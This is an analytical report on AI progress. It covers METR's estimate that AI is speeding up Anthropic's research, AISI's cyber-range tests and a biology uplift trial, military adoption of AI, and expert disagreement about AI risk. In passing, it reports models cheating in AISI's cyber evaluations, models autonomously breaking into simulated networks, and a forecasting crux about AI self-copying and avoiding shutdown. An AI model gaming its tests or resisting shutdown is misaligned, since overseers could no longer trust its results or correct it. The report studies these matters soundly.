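The figure of 1.9 depends heavily on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative methods gave results from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, it got 1.4. METR suggested two reasons why Anthropic's figure might be higher. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's older models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

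METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Treating the contributions as factors that multiply, rather than amounts that add, gives 2^0.8, or 1.74, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. If the pace is only 1.3 times its earlier level, which is near the bottom of METR's range, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times.

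METR also gave reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index consists largely of tasks with checkable answers, so progress on vaguer work may have been slower. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated growth in a model's practical effects.

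The report contains little direct evidence that the loop is sustaining itself. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research and rarely contributed on its own, although there were signs that this would soon change. METR found no major limit on methods, data or compute, including compute for experiments, that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and it changed its mind about the possible limits several times as it learned more.

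### Redactions and independence

Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed it to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

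Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions and agreed that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable if the details would help those companies, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from judging whether the missing evidence is stronger than the published evidence. One critic of intelligence-explosion forecasts wrote that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and finds the results alarming, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

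Some critics also question whether METR can be independent of a company that controls its access. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic offered one of the report's co-authors a job during the project, and the co-author declined. METR disclosed the offer and now requires people in that position to withdraw from the work. No METR employee owned Anthropic shares at the time, but METR acknowledges that some staff have close friends at AI companies.

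In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crude.

METR also thinks that Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

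The difference between slightly below two and slightly above two is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but it may matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

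Anthropic's next public estimates were consistent with its August claim. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report released with the model in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, which is short of a sustained doubling. The card for Haiku 5.5 then gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its own higher figure to including newer models that Anthropic had not released. A few recent models can therefore move the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, and the next few could move it again in either direction.

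METR may soon be able to publish more. In October, six of its employees began working at Anthropic under a separate agreement, with access similar to that of the company's own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish their assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Some details of how models are built remain off limits, so their work may not show what is driving the acceleration.

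### The companies' own figures

Anthropic has published more dramatic numbers than METR. In June it reported that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code added to the company's software in May. In September it reported that Claude, under human supervision, had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced these ratings. Todd, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that this research might be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

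Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They suggest that anyone who expects slow progress should reconsider once AI has substantially automated more than 50 percent of AI research. But the share of work automated can be misleading, because companies automate the easiest parts first. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and did nothing for the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 50 percent it would go twice as fast, and at 90 percent ten times as fast. Most of the possible acceleration would therefore come from automating the last and probably hardest parts.

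Code output has grown more than research output for similar reasons. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argues that AI has therefore more than doubled researchers' output, if a line of code is worth as much now as it was then. In one standard economic model, coding and other work each account for half of a researcher's output and can partly replace each other. In that model, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

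The rise in code is also evidence against a strict bottleneck. Suppose coding once took half of a researcher's time, and every project needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could complete only twice as many projects, with twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means either that the bottleneck is not strict or that much of the new code is worth less. A comment quoted in the discussion of Kwa's note supports the second explanation, describing a team that uses AI to test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree with his conclusion and that only Claude had checked his mathematics.

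Staff estimates are higher still. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

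If the polls were accurate, they would be evidence against an explosion. If AI makes Anthropic's employees 12 times as productive at the work it helps with, but the company progresses only twice as fast, Amdahl's law implies that AI can't speed up about 45 percent of the work. The company could then never progress more than 2.2 times as fast as it did without AI, and it would already be near that limit. If the true gain is only threefold, the share falls to 25 percent and the limit rises to four times. So the more employees exaggerate, the more room remains for further acceleration. The calculation is rough, because staff numbers and compute changed as well, but it shows why a large gain for individual researchers is not evidence of an approaching explosion.

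OpenAI's results are more modest. In September it announced an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the priorities. That month Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that AI's performance on OpenAI's real research tasks was flat. OpenAI's later figures, which run to October, show higher success rates on long tasks. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress when it used a measure similar to the one METR used at Anthropic. Mother Jones also considers OpenAI's published data richer than METR's.

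The two companies may measure progress differently, or Anthropic may have made better use of its models. Either way, one company's doubling is weak evidence about the whole industry. METR's estimate of 1.4 with all developers included also suggests that the effect is smaller elsewhere, or at least less visible in public models. Companies that want investors to believe in their products have a reason to report large gains, and Anthropic was about to sell shares when METR's report came out. But Anthropic's earlier public claim was lower than METR thought justified, so this incentive can't fully explain the gains it reported.

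### Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil

In his Hinton Lectures in November, Paul Christiano said he expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already begun to automate mathematics. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and do almost everything better than the best humans. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to be head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, but he spoke only for himself. He acknowledges that no quantitative model or set of similar past events can settle how likely an AI takeover is.

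The comparison with mathematics is partly convincing. AI research also has an automatic check, because a computer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss. AI can therefore learn by trial and error, as it did in mathematics. But software can check a proof with little computing power, while checking a training method may require a large share of a company's chips. AI research also has no automatic check on whether a research question was worth asking, or whether a test measures the right thing. Models lacked these kinds of judgement when METR asked them to design evaluations.

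Kokotajlo expects AI to acquire that judgement soon. He thinks AI will first take over coding, then get better at choosing experiments, and finally replace the researchers. Mother Jones quotes him as writing, after METR's report, that it "seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

Erdil, the co-founder of Mechanize, is more doubtful. In a debate with Kokotajlo, he reportedly put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50. The gap is smaller than it sounds. A 20 percent chance is large enough for any government to prepare for, and evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would raise 20 percent to 50. METR's finding may not be that strong, because one would expect a doubled pace at the start of an explosion, but also if AI were a very good assistant whose benefits were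 about to level off.

They disagree partly over how far good judgement can substitute for compute. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025, Erdil argued that progress in AI has depended on more compute as well as more researchers, so automating the researchers would not be enough. In terms of the model, he expects a low λ unless compute grows too. Kokotajlo accepts that experiments need chips, but he thinks AI with excellent research taste would learn far more from each one. METR did not find that compute for experiments was a serious limit, which favours Kokotajlo somewhat, but it had low confidence in the finding and Anthropic made redactions, so it is hard to give the finding much weight.

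Experts also disagree about how much AI research resembles the tasks that AI already does well. If it is mainly programming and measurable experiments, recent progress suggests that AI will master it soon. If it depends on abilities that no benchmark measures, such as noticing over several months that a line of work is leading nowhere, AI could automate most of a laboratory's tasks and the pace of research would still depend on people. The critics' point about learning on the job applies here, because much of a good researcher's judgement comes from remembering what has failed.

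The deepest disagreement is over whether a company can do all this by itself. On the same podcast, Erdil's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines were essential, but so were changes in farming, trade, transport and finance. By analogy, AI would need new chips, new data and experience from across the economy to keep improving. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to produce enormous economic growth eventually, but through many industries changing together. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is unusually self-contained, because its main ingredients are code, chips and data that a leading company already has. If he is right, most of the acceleration could happen before anyone outside the company had used the models. On Erdil's view, governments would instead see new abilities spread from one field to the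 next over years.

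## How soon would AI advances change cyber operations, weapons and armed forces?

AI has already begun to change cyber operations. Weapons that have to be tested and manufactured would change years later, and armed forces as a whole probably later still. The timing depends largely on how much of the work a computer can do by itself. Someone who expects very fast progress in AI can therefore still expect most of an army or navy to change slowly.

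Suppose one analyst expects AGI in 2028 and thinks armed forces will need 20 years to reorganise around it, while another expects AGI in 2038 but thinks reorganisation will take only five years. The first analyst expects the main military change in 2048, five years later than the second, despite expecting AGI sooner. Neither date would help much in predicting when AI will change cyber operations, which don't require AGI or a reorganised army.

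### Cyber operations

AI is unusually well suited to breaking into computer networks. The work is digital, so an agent can try something and often see within seconds whether it worked. Success is easy to recognise, because the agent either has control of the target machine or doesn't. Developers can therefore let models practise on simulated networks and reward them automatically, much as they do in mathematics.

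The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures a time horizon for cyber tasks at an 80 percent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

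Like METR's estimates, these rely on tests that have become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon, so the published figures understate what the models can do. But in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and cheating that testers miss can inflate scores.

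Attacking AISI's simulated networks is closer to a real attack, because the agent has to link many steps together. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. A later version of the same model finished it in six of ten, and also completed a second simulation, involving industrial equipment, that the earlier version had failed to complete. Nobody defended either network, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

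AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successful runs for the newer model and 11 for the older one. The results are very consistent, but all 23 successes were on one network, so they can't show how often the models would succeed on others.

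Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error let them start with more access than intended. The network had automatic protection but no security staff watching for intruders. It was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. But the models might have done better with better supporting software, a larger budget or a skilled human partner. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

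Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports him saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

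Low costs make even a modest success rate useful to an attacker. The newer model's median cost was $168 for each successful run, compared with $429 for the older one. If attempts on real networks cost about the same, an attacker could try a thousand networks for $168,000 and, with a 1 percent success rate, get into ten. A government that wants access to a particular well-guarded ministry gains less from cheap attempts, because each failure may alert the defenders.

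Breaking in is also only part of a military cyber operation. A state that wants to disable an enemy's air defences on the first day of a war must keep its access hidden, perhaps for years, and know what effect using that access will have. AISI's simulations don't test either ability. Espionage demands less, because a spy has achieved most of her aim once she has copied the files. AI will therefore probably help states steal secrets before it enables any of them to carry out the disabling cyber strike that Mitre described.

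Attackers have begun to use AI against governments. The Straits Times reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, although "AI-assisted" can mean anything from drafting a convincing email to running the whole operation.

### Biological weapons

Biology is harder for AI because someone has to do the work by hand. A language model can explain a laboratory method, but much of the skill lies in handling equipment and noticing when something looks wrong. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, and people usually learn it from someone who already has it.

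In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on five laboratory tasks that together represent part of the work of producing a virus.

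The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

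Combining the results of all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They designed this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. But other results also favored the AI group. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner.

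Before the results came in, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12 percent of the beginners would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. They overestimated how much AI would help, although forecasters have usually underestimated its benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference arises partly because experts write the benchmark questions, and experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. The beginners often couldn't, and those who used the models more did no better. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

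OpenAI nevertheless raised its risk rating for help with biological and chemical weapons to "high" in 2025. Its judgement and the trial's result can both be reasonable, because the trial measured the average effect on beginners, whereas a developer has to worry about the most dangerous people who might plausibly use its model, including some with scientific training. A developer also has to choose its safeguards before anyone has run a long trial, and relaxing them wrongly could do far more harm than keeping them unnecessarily.

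Some participants in the trial failed because the models gave them wrong technical information, which newer models may do less often. Better answers would help less when a beginner's problem is clumsy handling. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, because it supplied a working laboratory and the materials and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one project.

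The trial has little bearing on state weapons programmes, which employ trained biologists who can judge a model's suggestions. AI might help these biologists more than it helps beginners, but they depend on it less. A larger trial with 2026 models and enough time for more people to succeed would be the most useful new evidence for a government worried about amateurs.

Safeguards may also weaken as models spread. In October 2026, AISI tested protein models that anyone can download. It found that removing dangerous material from their training data was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

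### Can AI speed up weapons science?

Pruet and colleagues contrast the hope that AI will compress centuries of chemistry into decades with Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that it may slow science down. The disagreement matters for weapons because many advances that could upset a military balance are scientific. The paper's examples include coatings that hide aircraft from radar, batteries that keep drones running longer, and new ways to break encryption.

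*Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, a sceptical newsletter article, quotes two optimists. Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, compared the AI system's predictions of protein shapes to "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". People who share their optimism expect AI to connect findings from separate fields, recheck published results continuously and eventually run the whole cycle from hypothesis to experiment.

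In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor start by observing that scientific progress has not sped up even though scientists publish far more papers. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while most measures of progress stayed level or fell. In one survey, scientists judged the Nobel-winning discoveries of the 1980s to be about as important as those of the 1910s, although science involved far more people and money by then. They admit that each measure of progress has flaws.

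They think the flood of papers may be part of the problem. Scientists can read only so much, so they concentrate on work that is already famous, and unusual ideas get lost. AI would add to the flood by making papers easier to write. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites a 2026 study in *Nature* with a related conclusion in its title, that AI tools expand scientists' impact but "contract science's focus".

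AI can also introduce errors that are hard to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor report that mistakes in using machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, and that a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing Covid-19 with AI found no clinically useful tool. They are more worried that accurate predictions can lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very well, because they added a correction whenever the predictions failed. An AI system good at finding such corrections might delay the search for a better theory.

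This argument is stronger for university science than for weapons research. A secret laboratory doesn't depend on other scientists noticing its papers, and it can test a result directly instead of waiting for the field to agree. It may not need a correct theory either. A navy could use a reliable method of locating submarines even if nobody fully understood why it worked. AI could therefore help armed forces improve existing kinds of weapon while slowing some fundamental discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say a slowdown is not inevitable and may not occur in every field.

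The physical stages of weapons research are a firmer obstacle. *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* divides science into four stages and multiplies their productivities to get the total, then concludes that the weakest stage limits everything. The formula doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it implies that making one stage ten times as productive would make the whole ten times as productive, however slow the other stages were. Adding up the time each stage takes gives a better picture.

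Suppose a new weapon needs three years of research, three of design, four of testing and five of manufacture, 15 in all. If AI made research and design ten times as fast, they would take 0.6 years instead of six, and the total would fall to 9.6 years. Even instant research and design would leave nine years of testing and manufacture. AI would have to shorten those stages too to reduce the total further, for example by replacing some physical tests with simulations or by designing a weapon that existing factories can make. Simulations help only where scientists already understand the physics well or have plenty of data.

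By the same reasoning, AI could change some weapons much sooner than others. A new radar-absorbing coating has to survive rain, heat and years of flying, and somebody has to apply it to every aircraft, whereas a method for breaking a code doesn't have to be manufactured. Because AI has recently produced new mathematics, codebreaking may be the branch of military science that AI could change fastest. But no AI, however capable, could break a code that has no weaknesses.

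A breakthrough of this kind could also stay secret. Pruet and colleagues recall that researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, now a basic tool of internet security, years before anyone published it.

*AI in Science* concludes that AI helps research more in fields with plentiful data, such as parts of biology, than in physics, where informative anomalies are rare, and more with designing things than with choosing questions. In AISI's more recent Zero Energy test, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulations. The models could do this in hours because each experiment ran on a computer, whereas testing a magnetic sensor at sea means waiting for a ship.

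Pruet and colleagues think the case that AI will substantially advance science is getting stronger, but they acknowledge that researchers have rarely measured AI's effect on science.

### How quickly armed forces adopt AI

Even a finished invention can take decades to change the organisations that use it. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument about AI in general in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They expect its effects to take decades because people need time to find out what it is good for and to change how they work. Where mistakes could do serious harm, people also need time to learn when to trust it.

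Pruet and colleagues use the "normal technology" view to illustrate AI that improves gradually as developers add resources. But much of the view concerns how people use AI, so it doesn't depend on gradual improvement. Even if a laboratory made a sudden leap in 2027, an army might take until the 2040s to reorganise around it.

Electricity is the usual example of such a delay. Factory owners first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and left the rest of the factory as it was. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the work, which is partly why factory productivity took decades to rise. An army that uses AI to write the same reports for the same staff meetings resembles the factories that had replaced only the engine.

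If Jeffrey Ding is right that diffusion decides competition between great powers, having trained engineers and firms willing to adopt a technology matters more than inventing it first. A short American or Chinese lead in the best model would then decide little by itself. But Ding's argument is about economic strength over decades, so it gives less reason to discount a short lead in a single capability that one agency can use in secret.

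Danzig applies similar reasoning to armed forces in his point about assimilation. Other people Pruet and colleagues interviewed described how hard it is to move large organisations and persuade national leaders. One blamed "a visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information, meaning that officials had heard what AI could do but didn't really believe it. Armed forces face added difficulties because they keep much of their data on separate secret networks and can't find out in peacetime whether a new system would work in a war.

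As of February 2026, the effects of AI on national power were still limited. Pruet and colleagues estimated that the AI chips in the United States could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. Yet they concluded that output on that scale had not changed the foundations of national power, either because AI was not capable enough or because nobody had found the right methods. Specialised AI had begun to change warfare, and the war in Ukraine had shown how drones and digital operations can threaten large, expensive weapons.

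People who expect faster adoption reply that software spreads more easily than electric motors did. Pruet and colleagues note that about one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Cyber capabilities also spread quickly. In 2026 AISI found that leading models anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the gap stays at four to seven months, downloadable models will match it between January and April 2027. Haigh forecasts that this will happen some time in 2027.

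Rivalry can also shorten delays. Armies at war have a stronger reason than firms to adopt new tools quickly, because being late may lose them the war rather than some profit. Ukraine and Russia have adapted their drones and defences far faster than peacetime procurement would allow. But a government that waits until war begins to adopt AI may have too little time to train the people who must use it.

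The newest reply is that capable AI could speed up its own adoption by converting old data, rewriting software, training staff and answering their questions at any hour. The Astra models can work out an unfamiliar network in hours, which suggests that they could also do much of the technical work of connecting AI to an army's older systems. But they couldn't decide who is responsible when a system recommends the wrong target, or make a commander trust that system. If technical work caused half of a 20-year delay, AI that did almost all of that work would still leave a delay of at least ten years.

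The speed of adoption also depends on how many people have to change what they do. A cyber unit of a few hundred specialists can adopt a new model within weeks, whereas defending against that unit may require thousands of companies and public bodies to act. Haigh advised organisations to fix security flaws "within hours, not days" and to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He acknowledged that none of his advice was new, so many organisations have been slow to adopt existing defences. Slow adoption can therefore increase the danger in cyber operations, because attackers adopt AI before defenders do.

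The table sets out how the limits, evidence and opinions differ by field.

| Field | What limits speed | Best evidence | Range of expert views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks | Active defenders, safeguards on models, first access to the target | AISI: two models solved its hardest simulation in every completed run | From possible success against some company networks now, to no evidence yet that AI can evade a capable security team |
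| Biological weapons made by amateurs | Hand skills, materials, recognising wrong answers | Hong and colleagues: no significant benefit, but a wide interval and mid-2025 models | From a modest benefit for beginners to OpenAI's "high" risk rating |
| Codebreaking | Whether a weakness exists to be found | AI's recent results in mathematics, which are indirect evidence | From no effect on sound codes to a sudden, secret breakthrough |
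| New physical weapons | Experiments, materials, testing, manufacture | Few measurements; *AI in Science* finds that the benefit differs by field | From slower science to roughly ten times the past rate |
| Armed forces as a whole | Training, trust, procurement, reorganisation | Electrification, and the interviews by Pruet and colleagues | From several decades to a few years |

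## Why do experts who share the evidence still disagree?

Experts who agree on definitions and have seen the same data can still make very different forecasts because they start from different beliefs and compare AI with different past events. They also disagree about whom to trust, since much of the best evidence comes from companies with a stake in the answer. Even after arguing about AI risk for eight weeks, two groups hardly changed their minds, though they learned to explain each other's views well.

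Sarma et al. found that even colleagues with similar training and the same data often disagree. Their largely machine-written review is imperfect evidence, since human researchers had to remove invented citations and overstated claims from the drafts. But the disagreement within METR over Kwa's estimate fits the pattern.

### Different starting beliefs

Suppose two experts consider the claim that present methods are enough to produce human-level AI. One gives it a 5 percent chance and the other 50 percent. Then a model does something that both consider four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, tells each of them to multiply the odds by four:

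new odds = old odds × 4

The first expert's odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, or from 5 percent to 17 percent. The second's rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or from 50 percent to 80 percent. The gap between them grows from 45 percentage points to 63, although both took the evidence seriously and reasoned correctly.

More evidence of the same strength would eventually bring the two experts' estimates together. After two such results they would be at 46 and 94 percent, and after four at 93 and almost 100 percent. But the experts may disagree about how strong each result is. If the first expert thinks high test scores are only 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the first result moves him from 5 percent to 6.

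The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they started with identical beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice. People may also find it hard to learn each other's honest estimates. So a lasting disagreement doesn't prove that anyone is irrational. Some starting beliefs are still better founded than others, depending largely on which past cases an expert thinks are relevant.

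### Electricity, the bomb or a new species

Forecasters call such a set of past cases a comparison class or reference class. Suppose three experts agree that AGI will exist in 2030. One compares it with electricity, which took two to four decades to have its main effects, and so expects AGI's main effects between 2050 and 2070. The second compares it with nuclear weapons. The United States used atomic bombs within weeks of its first test, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later, so this expert expects an immediate military effect and a rival that catches up around 2034. The third compares it with the arrival of humans, who drove many large mammals to extinction and whose intelligence no other species has matched. She cares less about which country leads than about whether people will stay in control. These forecasts differ because the experts chose different comparisons, not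 because of any data about AI.

Each comparison fits AI only partly. Software can reach millions of users in a day, unlike an electric motor. Nuclear weapons require scarce material that governments can guard, but a spy can steal a finished AI model as a set of files. Early humans hunted other species for their own purposes, whereas companies build AI to serve customers, so the comparison with early humans depends on whether advanced AI would pursue goals that its developers did not intend.

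According to Webster's *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025), sceptics often choose a fourth comparison, the dot-com bubble. That comparison is a better guide to share prices than to technology. Internet shares collapsed after 2000, but the internet kept spreading, so a sceptic could correctly predict a fall in AI shares and still be wrong about the technology.

### Eight weeks of argument

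In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, after its Persuasion Tournament had failed to bring specialists and superforecasters to agreement. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The study was therefore more about risk than about when powerful AI will arrive, although a catastrophe by 2100 is less likely if it arrives late.

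The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of the most promising.

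The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of even that small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI. Another had looked more closely at how often other species died out after humans arrived, which suggests that evidence can change how people use a comparison class.

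Each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as that group did, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement. The cruxes also explained little of the gap. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, were weaker cruxes.

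The two sides were also waiting for different evidence, and what mattered greatly to one would often not sway the other. The questions most likely to change the concerned group's minds were mostly about whether researchers could make AI behave as intended, while those most likely to change the sceptics' minds were about lethal technologies and AI that tries to gain power.

The effects are small partly because a consistent forecaster's current belief has to equal the average of the beliefs she might hold later. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can therefore give no more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is 0.1 percent. The study ranked questions by the average change they would cause, so no question could score highly with a confident sceptic. A very surprising event might still change such a person's mind completely. The institute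 also did not ask how people would react if several of the cruxes happened together.

The two groups agreed more about timing than their risk forecasts suggest. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to displace humans, and that many uncommon tasks would still require people. The groups gave similar chances of AI causing at least one of several very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

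Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to the comparisons each group started from. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans appeared. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Discussing this difference in a reply to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, whereas a sceptic can simply say that it has never happened. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whichever side makes them.

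The second reader's objection is reasonable, since an argument with five independent steps, each 80 percent likely, has only a 33 percent chance of being right in full. But the concerned group made the same objection to the opposite view, because they thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive and several of these were unlikely. The number of steps in an argument depends partly on which outcome people treat as normal, so this objection also depends on the choice of comparison class.

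Adversarial collaborations have gone somewhat better in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) covers 29 scholars who took part in 13 of them. About 34 percent said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated. The study included only scholars who finished their projects, so it probably makes the method look more successful than it is. Those scholars could also test their theories in new studies, while the forecasters were arguing about events up to 77 years away.

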